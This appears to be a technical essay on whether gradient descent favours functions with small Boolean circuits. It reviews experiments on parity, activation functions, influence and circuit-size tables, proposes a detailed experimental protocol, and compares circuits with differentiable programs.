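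Another experiment from the same paper is harder to reconcile with any strong preference for small circuits. Abbe and colleagues trained an ordinary network on the parity of 15 bits, using only inputs with at most r ones. As they lowered r from 15 to 6, the learned function contained less of the full parity and more low-degree terms.

A learner that chose the smallest circuit that fits its training data would find parity even with r = 2, when it sees just 121 of the 32,768 inputs. These inputs show that all 15 bits matter, so a circuit needs at least 14 gates. If it has exactly 14, it must be a tree that reads each bit once. Each gate in the tree combines two groups of bits. The training examples include inputs with a one in only the first group, only the second, both or neither, and together these force the gate to be an XOR or its negation. Parity is therefore the only function with a 14-gate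 circuit that fits.

Abbe and colleagues prove the bias towards low degree for networks whose hidden layer stays random. With d input bits, a random neuron's average squared correlation with a parity of k bits is roughly 1/d^k, so including a larger parity takes much larger output weights. Gradient descent starting from zero output weights finds the solution with the smallest weights, and so the one with the lowest degree.

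### The activation function can change the preference

That proof depends on the activation function, the fixed nonlinear function that each neuron applies. If this function squares its input, a random neuron correlates about equally with single bits and with pairs of bits, so these correlations don't favour degree 1 over degree 2. With ReLU, the bias towards low degree still exists but is weaker.

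The activation function also affects what trained networks learn. In one *Neural Redshift* experiment, networks received a list of integers from 0 to 15 and had to decide whether the sum of the integers modulo M was at most M/2, where M was 10, 7 or 4. A smaller M makes the answer alternate faster as the sum grows. ReLU networks fit the training data for every M but generalised only when M was 10. Some networks with other activation functions, such as tanh or sine, learned all three tasks once the researchers had tuned a constant that scales the activation function's input.

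Circuit size ranks these tasks differently. If the integers are written in binary, only the last two bits of each matter when M is 4. Adding an integer to the running total then takes four gates, and 4d − 3 gates are enough for a list of d integers. When M is 10 or 7, all four bits of every integer matter, so the circuit needs at least 4d − 1 gates. ReLU networks therefore failed to learn the task with the smallest circuit. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the networks received each integer as a single number and would have had to compute its last two bits themselves.

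In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) searched for the best activation function for each of more than 20 data sets. For image classification, a search starting from ReLU found a smooth version of ReLU that improved accuracy only a little. On 16 tabular data sets, ordinary networks often did worse than decision trees, and the new activation functions closed the gap. The gains generally came from learning more complex functions, meaning ones whose output rises and falls more between data points.

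This measure doesn't capture the whole bias either. On photographs of house numbers, Teney and colleagues found that networks with different activation functions reached different accuracies at the same level of complexity. *Neural Redshift* also concludes that none of its measures fully describes an architecture's bias.

### Does circuit size matter once the rivals are held fixed?

No published study appears to have tested how much of the apparent bias towards small circuits would remain after accounting for other kinds of simplicity. That would require measuring circuit size and these alternatives on the same trained networks, then checking whether circuit size still predicts what they learn among functions that score alike on the other measures.

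The studies closest to this question used networks with random weights. Bhattamishra and colleagues sampled 200,000 transformers and LSTMs with seven input bits and calculated the total influence and imbalance of the functions the networks computed. They also measured the share of inputs where flipping a single bit can change the output, and the size of the smallest OR of ANDs that computes each function. Total influence correlated substantially with the other three measures. In *Neural Redshift*, frequency, polynomial order and Lempel-Ziv complexity were also closely correlated across random networks. When measures are this closely related, finding that complex functions are rare by one of them gives little evidence about which one matters.

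*Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks* (2026) used Fourier degree and total influence together to choose five-bit functions for training. The networks' accuracy on these functions had a similar distribution to accuracy on functions chosen uniformly at random. This result checks the choice of functions but doesn't show which of the two measures better predicts learning.

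Where the measures disagree, the best predictor depends on the setting. Imbalance works best for a single random neuron, total influence for transformers choosing between majority and parity, and degree for inputs that training leaves out. Circuit size with XOR gates allowed is not the best predictor in any of these cases. But most of the evidence against it involves parity, which has the highest possible influence and degree. Networks are clearly biased against parity more than its circuit size would suggest, but circuit size could still matter among functions with moderate influence.

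The multiplexer and the majority of three bits are a better pair for checking that. Both are balanced and have a total influence of 1.5, but the multiplexer needs three gates and the majority needs four. Even this pair isn't perfectly matched, because the multiplexer also has a lower degree.

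## What experiment would test the hypothesis directly?

Functions with small circuits also tend to be simple in other ways, so a direct test must separate circuit size from other kinds of simplicity. Nobody appears to have published such a test, and the protocol below is a proposal. It uses functions of four bits because their exact circuit sizes have been tabulated and because only 256 functions fit any eight training rows. We can train many networks on the same eight rows, count how often they learn each function, and compare the counts with those expected under a circuit prior. A second experiment embeds functions of known circuit size in inputs with many more bits.

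### The closest earlier experiments

Franco (2001), in *A Measure for the complexity of Boolean functions related to their implementation*, trained networks with seven hidden neurons on every Boolean function of four bits. Each network learned from eight rows of the truth table. Franco used four more rows to decide when to stop training and the remaining four to test the network. Test accuracy fell as total influence rose, from 100 per cent for the constant functions to 65 per cent for functions with 30 to 40 per cent of the maximum influence and 35 per cent for those with 80 to 90 per cent.

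Networks reached 50 per cent accuracy on parity and its negation, which have the maximum influence, but did worse on the 96 functions with the next-highest influence. Those functions all need more gates than parity, so a preference for small circuits could explain the difference. Franco gives the difference little weight because it rests on only two functions. Guessing on four test rows also gives accuracy a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, about as large as the average spread Franco found among functions with similar influence.

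To see which functions a network favours, we have to record the function it computes. Accuracy wouldn't be a good measure of the bias, even with more test rows. For every target, another target has the same outputs on the training rows and the opposite outputs on all the others, so any learner gets exactly half of the unseen rows right, averaged over all 65,536 targets.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues recorded this in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), the preprint of their study of seven-bit functions. But 1,000 runs per target are too few to measure how often training finds each of the 2^64 functions that fit the training data. They grouped the functions by complexity, which we don't have to do with four bits.

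### Exact circuit sizes

Donald Knuth worked out the smallest circuit for every function of four and five bits. Haaswijk, Testa and colleagues, in *Classifying Functions with Exact Synthesis*, reproduce his counts, which treat every two-input gate as one gate and negation as free:

| Gates needed | Functions of four bits | Functions of five bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 |
| 1 | 60 | 100 |
| 2 | 456 | 1,140 |
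| 3 | 2,474 | 11,570 |
| 4 | 10,624 | 109,826 |
| 5 | 24,184 | 995,240 |
| 6 | 25,008 | 8,430,800 |
| 7 | 2,720 | 63,401,728 |
| 8 | – | 383,877,392 |
| 9 | – | 1,519,125,536 |
| 10 | – | 2,123,645,248 |
| 11 | – | 195,366,784 |
| 12 | – | 1,920 |

Reordering or negating the inputs, or negating the output, doesn't change a function's circuit size. The four-bit functions therefore form 222 classes, and a search has to cover only one function from each. A computer can enumerate circuits until it has found one for every class.

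The Boolean functions of five bits fall into 616,126 classes. The blog post *Five-input Boolean circuits* explains how Knuth avoided a full search by building circuits for harder functions out of circuits for easier ones, and searching separately for the functions he couldn't handle this way. The post also introduces a database that returns a smallest circuit for any five-bit function in about 209 nanoseconds.

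Checking that a circuit computes a function is easy, but checking that no smaller circuit does requires another exhaustive search. Goucher reported in a 2022 note added to *4-input 2-output Boolean circuits* (2020) that an independent search had matched Knuth's five-bit table exactly. Six-bit functions fall into about 200 trillion classes, too many for these methods to produce a complete table.

### Training and counting

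We first choose 200 training sets. For each circuit size from zero to seven, we draw 25 targets at random, allowing repeats, and pick eight random rows of each target's truth table. Very small circuits will fit some of these training sets but not others.

For each training set, we train 100,000 networks from fresh random weights and stop each one as soon as it gets all eight rows right. The network's outputs on the other eight rows identify which of the 256 functions it has learned. A reasonable starting point is a network with two hidden layers of 64 tanh neurons, which has 4,545 adjustable numbers. If each run takes 1,000 steps, the 20 million runs need about 4 × 10^15 arithmetic operations, which would take hours on one graphics processor.

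Some runs will never fit all eight rows. We should report the number of these runs for each training set rather than silently replace them, because failures may be more common for some targets than others. Franco's networks had 6 per cent training error on parity and its negation when training ended, compared with an average of 0.9 per cent.

We also need the networks' own Bayesian posterior. With four bits, we can estimate it from the truth tables of, say, 10^10 networks with random weights, and we can use the same sample for all 200 training sets. Unlike the earlier comparisons on images, this doesn't require treating the network as infinitely wide.

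### From circuits to predictions

The simplest prediction uses only the table of sizes. If C(f) is the circuit size of f, the predicted probability of f after training on S is

Q(f|S) ∝ 2^(−β·C(f)), for the 256 functions that fit S.

The number β sets how steeply probability falls with size. When β is 4, each extra gate divides the probability by 16.

A full circuit prior also depends on how many circuits compute each function. We can count them by writing each circuit as a list of gates whose last gate gives the output. Each gate reads two different wires and computes one of the ten two-bit functions that depend on both. The first gate can read any of six pairs of inputs, so there are 60 one-gate circuits. The second gate can also read the first gate's output, so it has ten possible pairs and 100 choices, which gives 6,000 two-gate circuits.

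In the example from the beginning, the intended rule is "the first two bits are both 1" and the training set contains the rows in which the fourth bit is 0. Of the 6,000 two-gate circuits:

- 76 compute the intended rule. In 60 of these the first gate is idle.
- Six compute "the first two bits are both 1 and the fourth is 0".
- Two compute each of the other six functions that fit S and need two gates.

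Suppose the prior gives one-gate circuits a total probability of 1/4 and two-gate circuits 1/8, and treats circuits of the same size as equally likely. Counting only these circuits, the intended rule is 46 times as probable as the second function in the list and 138 times as probable as each of the other six. The second function is three times as probable as each of those six because it is an AND of three bits, which a circuit can combine in any order.

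The enumeration must go up to seven gates to give every function some probability. There are 900,000 circuits with three gates, 53 billion with five and 8.6 × 10^15 with seven, which is too many to list. Goucher's search merged circuits that compute the same set of intermediate functions, up to reordering and negation, and left out those with redundant gates. This reduced the seven-gate circuits to about 45 million cases. A prior that excludes circuits with redundant gates could use such a list directly, weighting each case by the number of circuits it represents.

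### Scoring the predictions

A good prediction gives high probability to the functions that networks actually learn. We can therefore score it by

score = average of log2 Q(f|S) over held-out runs,

where f is the function that the run found and S is its training set. Scores closer to zero are better. We choose β using 100 of the training sets and calculate the score on the other 100, so the prediction can't benefit from being fitted to the runs that test it.

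We can compare each score with a baseline and a practical upper limit. Treating all 256 functions as equally likely gives the baseline, −8 bits. For the upper limit, we can use how often each function appears in half of the runs on a training set to predict the other half. If the limit were −3 bits and the circuit prior scored −4, the prior would achieve four fifths of the possible improvement over the baseline.

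We should test rival measures, such as total influence and Fourier degree, in the same way, substituting each for C(f) in the formula and giving each its own β. The networks' Bayesian posterior needs no β. Lempel-Ziv complexity depends on the order of the rows, so we should average it over all orders of the input bits.

A single run can make the average score infinitely bad if the prediction gave zero probability to the function that run found. Mixing every prediction with 1 per cent of the uniform distribution prevents this, because every function then has a predicted probability of at least 1/25,600. But a function that never appears in 100,000 runs could have a true frequency of 10^(−5) or 10^(−15), so the score can't test how well a circuit prior ranks functions that training almost never finds.

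Scoring individual functions also avoids a counting problem. Networks might often learn functions with five gates just because so many functions need five gates.

### An example with invented counts

A two-bit version of the experiment is small enough to work through by hand. In the training set, input 00 has output 0 and input 01 has output 1. The outputs for 10 and 11 are hidden, so four functions fit the data. The counts and the Bayesian posterior in this table are invented. One prediction divides a function's probability by 4 for each extra gate, and the other divides it by 4 for each extra unit of influence.

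| Function | Gates | Total influence | Runs out of 1,000 (invented) | Prediction from circuit size | Prediction from influence | Bayesian posterior (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ | 0 | 1 | 620 | 57.1% | 30.8% | 55% |
| x₁ OR x₂ | 1 | 1 | 190 | 14.3% | 30.8% | 20% |
| x₂ and not x₁ | 1 | 1 | 150 | 14.3% | 30.8% | 20% |
| x₁ XOR x₂ | 1 | 2 | 40 | 14.3% | 7.7% | 5% |
| Score in bits | | | | −1.57 | −1.78 | −1.50 |

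The score for circuit size is 0.62 × log2(0.571) + 0.38 × log2(0.143), or −1.57 bits. The uniform prediction scores −2, and the best possible score with these counts is −1.48.

Circuit size scores better than influence here because it explains why x₂ is so common. But it can't explain why networks found XOR much less often than OR, since each needs one gate. Penalising both gates and influence gives predictions of 64, 16, 16 and 4 per cent, and raises the score to −1.48. With real data, this pattern would mean that circuit size accounts for only part of the bias. The Bayesian posterior's good score would suggest that gradient descent's mixed bias comes mostly from the random weights.

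### Holding the other measures fixed

A prediction based on circuit size alone could score well just because circuit size overlaps with the rival measures. In random networks, for instance, Valle Pérez and colleagues found that a function's probability also correlated with two measures of sensitivity. The important comparison is therefore between a prediction that uses all the rivals and one that adds circuit size to them:

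Q(f|S) ∝ 2^(−β·C(f) − γ·I(f) − …),

where I(f) is total influence and the dots stand for the other measures. If adding C(f) doesn't improve the score on held-out training sets, the rivals explain everything that circuit size seemed to explain.

This method assumes that each measure affects the logarithm of the probability in a straight line. Comparing functions that match on the rivals doesn't require that assumption. The multiplexer and three-bit majority differ in degree, but these two functions of four bits are a closer match:

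- (x₁ AND x₂) XOR (x₃ AND x₄), which needs three gates.
- (x₁ AND x₂) XOR (x₂ AND x₃) XOR (x₃ AND x₄), which needs four.

The second expression has five gates as written, but we can reduce this to four by computing x₂ AND (x₁ XOR x₃) and then taking the XOR with x₃ AND x₄. Three gates aren't enough, because a three-gate circuit that depends on four bits must read each bit exactly once, and no such circuit computes the function.

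Both functions have six ones in their truth tables, a total influence of 2 and a Fourier degree of 4. Each function's 16 Fourier coefficients are all +1/4 or −1/4, so the two functions also have the same noise stability. A Bayesian learner whose prior depended only on these measures would find them equally often.

The two functions differ only on the four rows in which x₂ and x₃ are both 1. There are 495 ways to choose eight training rows from the other 12, and both functions fit all of these training sets. We can train networks on each one and count how often they find each function. If they don't find the three-gate function consistently more often, that is evidence against a circuit prior, and none of the matched measures can explain it away.

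One pair could still differ in some way that nobody has thought to measure, but the five-bit table allows many more comparisons. A training set of 16 rows leaves 65,536 functions that fit, and we could look up all their circuit sizes in the database in about 14 milliseconds. But 85 per cent of five-bit functions need nine or ten gates, so we would have to choose the pairs deliberately.

### Network and training settings

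A result from one network could depend on details that have nothing to do with circuits. We should repeat the experiment while changing one setting at a time:

| Setting | Values to try | Why it might matter |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 neurons per layer | Very wide networks with the standard scaling stop learning features |
| Depth | 1, 2, 4 and 8 hidden layers | Shallow networks may favour functions with shallow circuits |
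| Optimiser | Full-batch gradient descent, SGD on one example at a time, Adam | Each takes a different route through the weights |
| Weight decay | None, weak and strong | Small weights may correspond to small circuits, as they do to short DNFs in the network built from clauses |
| Stopping time | The first perfect fit, and ten times as many steps | Outputs on hidden rows can change after the network fits the training rows |

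The experiment should vary width under both the standard scaling of the output and the mean-field scaling. Only the mean-field version is close to the setting of Vaintrob and Hänni's theorem, which also assumes a bounded activation function such as tanh. ReLU networks are worth testing too, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

Earlier evidence suggests that width affects some functions more than others. Franco also trained networks with two to 29 hidden neurons on symmetric functions of eight bits, whose output depends only on the number of ones. Very large networks seemed to help only on functions with less than 30 per cent of the maximum influence. Franco interpreted this to mean that extra neurons add far more weight settings that produce simple functions than settings that produce complex ones.

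### Negated inputs

Knuth's tables don't count negations towards circuit size, so "all four bits are 1" and "all four bits are 0" have the same circuit size. Whether a network treats the two functions alike depends on how we encode the inputs.

If the inputs are +1 and −1, negating a bit has the same effect as reversing the signs of its weights. So if weights are as likely to be positive as negative, and we negate the same bit in the training rows, the network must treat a function the same with or without the negation. Passing this test is therefore no evidence for a circuit prior.

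If the inputs are 0 and 1, negating a bit replaces x with 1 − x, which also changes each neuron's bias, so training need not treat the two versions alike. In an extreme case, a ReLU network without biases always outputs 0 when all its inputs are 0, so it can compute "all four bits are 1" but not "all four bits are 0".

We should therefore run the experiment with both kinds of input. With 0 and 1, we should compare functions within the same one of the 222 classes. If their frequencies differ by more than those of functions whose circuits differ in size by one gate, how we encode the inputs matters more than circuit size.

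### Choosing the prior before seeing the data

The experimenter can also change the circuit prior by changing which gates are allowed. Four-bit parity needs three gates if XOR counts as one gate, nine if the circuit can use only AND and OR, and two if gates can read three bits. The AND of four bits needs three gates in the first two cases and two in the third. According to *Minimal Boolean Formulas*, four-bit parity takes 15 operations as an AND/OR formula, which can't reuse intermediate results.

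Tables for other gate sets exist or are easy to compute. *Results of the Synthesis of Optimal Networks of AND and OR Gates* (Culliney, Young and colleagues, 1979) gives the best AND/OR networks for all 222 classes, minimising first the number of gates and then the number of connections. For gates with three inputs, Haaswijk and colleagues used a logic solver to check whether a circuit with no gates could compute the function, then one gate, then two, until they found a circuit that did. No four-bit class took more than 0.005 seconds. With these larger gates, every four-bit function needs at most three gates, and all but 942 need two or three, so this table gives the test less variation in circuit size.

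This freedom becomes a problem if we choose the gate set after seeing the results. For example, if networks avoid parity, we could switch to AND/OR gates or give XOR extra weight when measuring circuit size. With enough separate weights, a "circuit prior" could fit almost any pattern. Hänni suggests in *some afaik-open problems relating to bridging parametrized bayes with sth like solomonoff* choosing the type of circuit that best suits a proof. That is sensible when looking for a theorem, but for an experiment we should name one gate set in advance and treat the others as secondary tests.

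As a further check, we randomly exchange circuit sizes among classes with the same number of ones and similar influence, choose β again and recalculate the score. We repeat this 1,000 times. The true table should score better than nearly all the shuffled tables. If it doesn't, its good score came from the measures that the shuffling preserved.

### Hidden functions of known size

Four-bit functions can't show how the amount of training data required grows with circuit size. For that we need more input bits, but complete tables of minimum circuit size stop at five. One solution is to use 30 input bits and a target that depends on only five of them, without giving the network their positions. The five-bit table still gives the exact minimum size, because the other 25 bits can't make a smaller circuit possible. If a circuit used them, we could set them to 0 and get a circuit for the five-bit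 function that is no larger.

We can then compare targets that need between four and ten gates while keeping influence fixed. *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks* is a partial precedent because it sampled 2,000 five-bit functions to match a chosen distribution of degree and total influence. We should also match the number of ones and, as closely as possible, the squared Fourier weight on parities of each size. Otherwise some targets would give gradient descent more early guidance than others.

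For each target, we measure how many random examples it takes for half of the networks to get at least 99 per cent of new inputs right. Two kinds of simplicity lead to different expectations:

- Describing a circuit on 30 inputs takes about 57 bits for four gates and 146 for ten. A Bayesian learner with the simplicity-weighted circuit prior would therefore tend to need more examples for the ten-gate targets.
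- A learner that preferred functions of few bits, and had no preference among them, would need about 17 bits to identify the five relevant inputs and 32 for their truth table. The total is 49 bits whatever the circuit size.

If the number of examples needed to learn a function rises with its circuit size, that supports the hypothesis that gradient descent favours small circuits. If the number doesn't change, the networks may just be biased towards functions that ignore most of the input.

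To go beyond 12 gates, we can label the examples with random circuits of 10, 20 or 40 gates on the same 30 inputs. Their descriptions take about 146, 306 and 650 bits, so the upper bound on the Bayesian learner's mistakes roughly doubles each time the number of gates doubles. We keep only circuits whose estimated influence and share of outputs equal to 1 fall within narrow ranges.

### Problems with planted circuits

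A random 40-gate circuit may compute a function that needs only ten gates. *Five-input Boolean circuits* describes circuit-optimisation programs, such as Berkeley's ABC, that repeatedly replace small parts of a circuit with more efficient ones. We should run every planted circuit through such a program and use the smaller size. That size is still only an upper limit on the number of gates the function needs. The only easy lower limit is k − 1 gates for a function that depends on k bits, so for some planted circuits we will know only a range for the minimum size.

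Even a function that needs 40 gates may be easy to approximate. The 20-bit example in the discussion of influence needed more than 290 gates, but a network could get about 98 per cent of inputs right by returning the first bit. The planted targets should therefore be functions for which a search finds no short circuit that approximates them well.

The share of inputs for which a function outputs 1 could also skew the results. In *Understanding Boolean Function Learnability on Deep Neural Networks*, Tavares, Avelar and colleagues (2020) trained networks on formulas that describe valid colourings of a graph. The networks perfectly learned about 65 per cent of the formulas for the smallest graphs, compared with nearly 90 per cent for most larger ones. They suggest that the smaller formulas were harder because they had fewer inputs with output 1 to learn from. Without balanced targets, we could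 mistake this effect for a preference for large circuits.

We should also keep the correlation between each planted gate and the final output fixed, because Malach and Shalev-Shwartz showed that it can determine whether training succeeds. We should separate two kinds of failure as well. If a network fits the training examples but gets new inputs wrong, gradient descent has favoured another function. If the network never fits the examples, gradient descent may have failed to find any solution, which is little evidence about which functions it favours.

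### Two learners for comparison

A kernel method with inputs of +1 and −1 can serve as a negative control. According to Hänni's calculation, its penalty on a parity depends only on the parity's number of bits, so it should learn targets with matching Fourier weights about equally fast, whatever their circuit size. If it learns the targets with small circuits faster, we haven't matched the targets well enough.

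As a positive control, we could train a model designed to search over circuits. Li, Kratsios and colleagues built one in *Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal* (2026). Each unit applies one of the 16 two-bit gates to two inputs from the layer below. Gradient descent adjusts the probabilities of the possible gates and inputs, and every sample from the model is a valid circuit. When trained on complete truth tables, it computed 97.1 per cent of functions exactly, compared with 98.7 to 99.9 per cent for ordinary networks. Nobody appears to have tested which functions it favours when half the table is missing from training. Even this model might not favour small circuits, because its number of units is fixed and it has no explicit penalty for using them.

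Li and colleagues also found that only about 20 per cent of the hidden units in the ordinary networks behaved like gates, taking just two values across all inputs. The experiment should therefore assess a network by the function it computes rather than by whether its hidden units resemble a circuit.

Another test is to vary the width of ordinary networks. If gradient descent behaves like Vaintrob and Hänni's Bayesian learner, the number of examples needed should level off as mean-field networks get wider, whereas with the standard scaling it should approach the number the kernel method needs. In the discussion of *A circuit prior in NN-bayes*, Vaintrob reports that training on a parity task with intermediate outputs seems to stabilise with width, but only slowly, so the test should include networks much wider than the task requires.

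### What each result would mean

The table gives criteria for the three versions of the hypothesis. "Matched" functions are those with the same number of ones, influence and degree.

| Version | Support | Weaken | Refute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights favour small circuits | Among matched functions, P(f) falls with circuit size for several common architectures and weight distributions | It falls for only one architecture or weight distribution | It doesn't fall for any of them |
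| Bayesian learning favours small circuits | Circuit size improves predictions of P(f\|S) on most training sets, including those that rule out trivial functions | It helps only when a constant or a single input bit fits the data | It adds nothing to the rival measures |
| Gradient descent favours small circuits | Circuit size improves predictions of what networks learn, and hidden functions with more gates need more examples | The effect appears only with certain optimisers, or only when the gates correlate with the output | Neither effect appears in any setting |

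Experimenters should also decide beforehand how large an effect would support the hypothesis, because with millions of runs even a negligible improvement in the score will be statistically clear. One reasonable threshold is that adding circuit size to the rivals must improve the score by at least 0.1 bits per run. The stronger claim, that training finds functions about as often as a learner with a circuit prior would, might require circuit size alone to achieve 80 per cent of the possible improvement over the uniform prediction. Experimenters should judge reliability by how much the results vary between training sets, because 100,000 runs on one training set are all evidence about the same 256 functions.

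Comparing the scores would also show where a bias comes from. If the networks' Bayesian posterior predicts well which functions training finds and circuit size doesn't, gradient descent is close to Bayesian sampling, but the prior isn't a circuit prior. If circuit size predicts them better than the posterior does, gradient descent must add a preference for small circuits that isn't in the prior given by random weights.

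A negative result would count against the hypothesis only for the networks and gate set we tested. It couldn't contradict Vaintrob and Hänni's theorem, which doesn't constrain how a learner ranks functions of four bits.

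## Why might gradient descent search circuits more easily than programs?

The experiment proposed above compares circuit size with measures such as total influence, but not with program length, which Solomonoff induction uses. Some researchers describe deep learning as a search for short programs instead of small circuits. These differ because a program can run the same instruction many times on one input, whereas a circuit uses each gate only once.

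### What a loop saves

A program can compute the parity of 1,000 bits by starting with 0 and flipping it every time it reads a 1. The loop is a few lines long, and a longer input increases its running time but not the length of the code. A circuit for the same function needs 999 XOR gates, which take about 26,000 bits to describe.

We can turn any circuit into a program by listing its gates and adding a short routine that evaluates them in order. A function with a small circuit therefore has a fairly short program that runs quickly.

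The size of a circuit built from a program depends on how long the program runs. The memory cell that a program reads next may depend on its input, so the obvious circuit includes a copy of every memory cell for every step. A program that runs for T steps can then need about T² gates. Nicholas Pippenger and Michael Fischer proved in 1979 that about T·log T gates are enough. They rearranged the computation so that the machine visits its memory cells in the same order whatever the input, and each step of the rearranged computation needs only a fixed number of gates. Ignoring constants, a program that runs for a million steps becomes a circuit with about 20 million gates instead of a trillion.

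A short program that runs for a very long time may compute a function that has no small circuit. For example, a short program can go through the truth tables of 20-bit Boolean functions in order and pick the first one that needs more than 13,107 gates. Shannon's counting argument guarantees that such a function exists. Finding it by brute force would take more than 2^300,000 steps.

Eric Allender and colleagues made the connection exact in 2006 with a measure called KT, which *Minimum Circuit Size, Graph Isomorphism, and Related Problems* (2017) uses to study circuit size. To find the KT of a truth table, consider every description d from which a fixed computer can work out any requested row. KT is the smallest possible total of the length of d and the time the computer needs to answer. If κ is the KT of a function of n bits and s is its circuit size, counting inputs and connections, then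 according to *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026),

s ≤ C·κ²(κ² + n) and κ ≤ C·s²(log s + log n),

where C is a constant. *A note on dimensions of polynomial size circuits* gives bounds with smaller powers.

A function therefore has a small circuit if and only if it has a short, fast program, up to a polynomial. A circuit prior is roughly a program prior that penalises running time as well as length. The match is loose, since a κ of 1,000 allows about 10^12 gates even if C is 1. But for a fixed number of input bits, circuits and fast programs cover much the same functions. The remaining question is which of the two gradient descent can search.

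### Softening gates and softening programs

Hänni argues in *some afaik-open problems relating to bridging parametrized bayes* that neural networks "are already circuity things". An ordinary feedforward network passes signals through a fixed arrangement of neurons, each of which acts once per input. He hopes for a precise link between networks and circuits, and doubts that anyone will find an equally precise one between networks and programs.

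Gradient descent also needs choices that it can change gradually. We can soften a gate by letting its inputs a and b be any numbers between 0 and 1, and replacing AND with ab, OR with a + b − ab, and XOR with a + b − 2ab. The gate outputs a weighted average of all 16 two-bit functions. Suppose the weights are 0.6 on AND and 0.4 on XOR. If both inputs are 1, the gate outputs 0.6. If the right answer is 1, gradient descent increases the weight on AND.

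A program also has to keep track of which instruction comes next. In *Differentiable Functional Program Interpreters* (2016), the state of a running program consists of an instruction pointer, registers that hold intermediate values, and a larger memory. Softening the pointer spreads it over several instructions, so the program partly executes all of them and blends the results.

This blending can create states that no real run would produce. Suppose one branch of a program sets two registers to 1 and the other sets both to 0, so the registers are always equal in a real run. If the softened program gives each branch half the weight and stores each register's probabilities separately, it records each register as equally likely to be 0 or 1. An instruction that checks whether they are equal then gets the wrong answer half the time. With an undecided branch at each of 18 steps, the final state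 can be a blend of 262,144 paths.

Softened circuits have a milder version of the same problem. If a wire has the value 0.5 and feeds both inputs of an XOR gate, the softened gate outputs 0.5, although the XOR of a bit with itself is always 0.

Loops add another difficulty, because changing one instruction changes every iteration. Suppose a loop in a softened program runs 20 times, with a weight of 0.9 on the right instruction. If any other instruction ruins the answer, the program succeeds with probability 0.12. Lowering the weight to 0.8 reduces this to 0.012. A circuit with 20 separately adjustable gates, each with a weight of 0.9 on the right operation, also succeeds with probability 0.12, but lowering one gate's weight to 0.8 reduces it only to 0.11. But a correct change to the loop improves all 20 steps at once, so it isn't obvious that reuse makes learning harder overall.

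Softening can also change which programs count as simple. *Simple versus Short* considers a Bayesian learner whose programs have a small chance ε of misreading each symbol of their own code. If one misreading spoils the answer, the chance of an error is proportional to ε. If the program can recover from any single misreading, the chance is at most proportional to ε². The learner therefore prefers programs that correct their own errors to equally long programs that don't. A program can correct errors by, for instance, running a calculation several times and taking a majority vote. It is unknown whether neural network training has this preference.

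### Circuits and programs in one experiment

In *TerpreT*, Gaunt, Kushman and colleagues (2016) tested gradient descent on softened circuits and softened programs. They built a language for describing different kinds of machine, and tried gradient descent and three other search methods on each task. For each task in the table below, they ran gradient descent 2,400 times, with 20 random starts for each of 120 combinations of training settings.

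| Task | Machine | Possible programs | Steps | Successful runs, all settings | Successful runs, best settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invert every bit on a tape | Turing machine | 10^4 | 6 | 51% | 100% |
| Subtract 1 from a binary number | Turing machine | 10^9 | 9 | 2% | 25% |
| Add three bits | Boolean circuit | 10^13 | 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Look up an entry in a list | Program with branches | 10^14 | 5 | 1.1% | 50% |
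| Subtract 1 from every entry in a list | Program with branches | 10^19 | 18 | 0.04% | 5% |

At face value, the results from Gaunt and colleagues contradict the idea that gradient descent searches circuits more easily than programs. It failed on all three circuit tasks they tried, but learned several programs, including some with loops. Training five times as long on adding three bits produced only three successes in 2,400 runs.

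However, the circuit tasks were hard for reasons unrelated to circuits in general. One task was to add three bits. The lowest bit of the sum is their parity, and gradient descent often has trouble with parity. Another task was to swap two bits if a third is 1, and the familiar four-gate solution uses three XOR gates.

The list look-up was also an easy test of programs because a program can do it without repeating a step. Subtracting 1 from every entry needs a loop, and only one run succeeded, which is the 0.04 per cent in the table. When Gaunt and colleagues described the same task in a language closer to assembly code, every run failed.

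The circuits also had exactly as many gates and wires as the smallest solution needed. Gradient descent succeeded more often when Gaunt and colleagues allowed more. It found a NAND gate from 36 per cent of random starts with two gates and two wires, and from 60 per cent with three of each. Extra gates and wires also helped it learn to add three bits, with no clear increase in the expected time to find a solution. Extra resources generally slowed SKETCH, a program that searches by solving logical constraints.

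Wide networks may learn more easily because they can improve many partial circuits at once. Gaunt and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, which they did not test, for why an earlier model solved tasks that their own method couldn't. That model executed every instruction at every step, which might have let it develop several candidate solutions in parallel.

Softening can trap gradient descent even without loops or branches. In another test, K unknown bits stood in a ring, the first was known to be 0, and each pair of neighbours had to have an even sum. The only solution is all zeros, but gradient descent can get stuck with a block of ones in the middle and a value of 0.5 at each end of the block. Moving either of these values towards 0 improves the match with one neighbour exactly as fast as it worsens the match with the other. The number of these traps grows exponentially with K. Plain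 gradient descent found the solution in every run with four bits, in 14 per cent of runs with 16 and in none with 32.

SKETCH solved all 12 tasks in the main comparison. Gradient descent was therefore a poor way to search for either small circuits or short programs when the search space contained little more than the answer.

### Later designs avoid the instruction pointer

*Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2022) applies gradient descent to much larger circuits. Each gate reads two randomly chosen wires from the previous layer, and training adjusts only the weights on the 16 possible functions of its two inputs. After training, each gate keeps its most heavily weighted function, which leaves an ordinary Boolean circuit. *From MNIST to ImageNet* (2025) contrasts this with earlier methods that evolved circuits by random mutation. Those methods worked on small tasks but scaled poorly.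 *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2024) extends the design to layers that apply the same gates across an image.

These networks have far more gates than a minimal circuit, and they don't have to learn the wiring. A gate can still ignore one of its inputs, because the 16 functions include copying either input. Their success therefore agrees with what Gaunt and colleagues found when they added spare gates, but it isn't evidence that training prefers small circuits, because the designer fixes the number of gates.

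Depth remains a problem. A gate that gives all 16 functions equal weight outputs 0.5 whatever its inputs, so it passes no gradient back to earlier gates. Unequal starting weights let some gradient through, but it can fade over many layers. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) describes its method as addressing this problem.

Gradient descent can also search for programs if the language suits it. In *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages*, Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues (2026) trained one network to invent its own set of instructions and another to execute them. Given examples of a new task, the system guesses a sequence of instructions, then improves it by gradient descent from several starting points.

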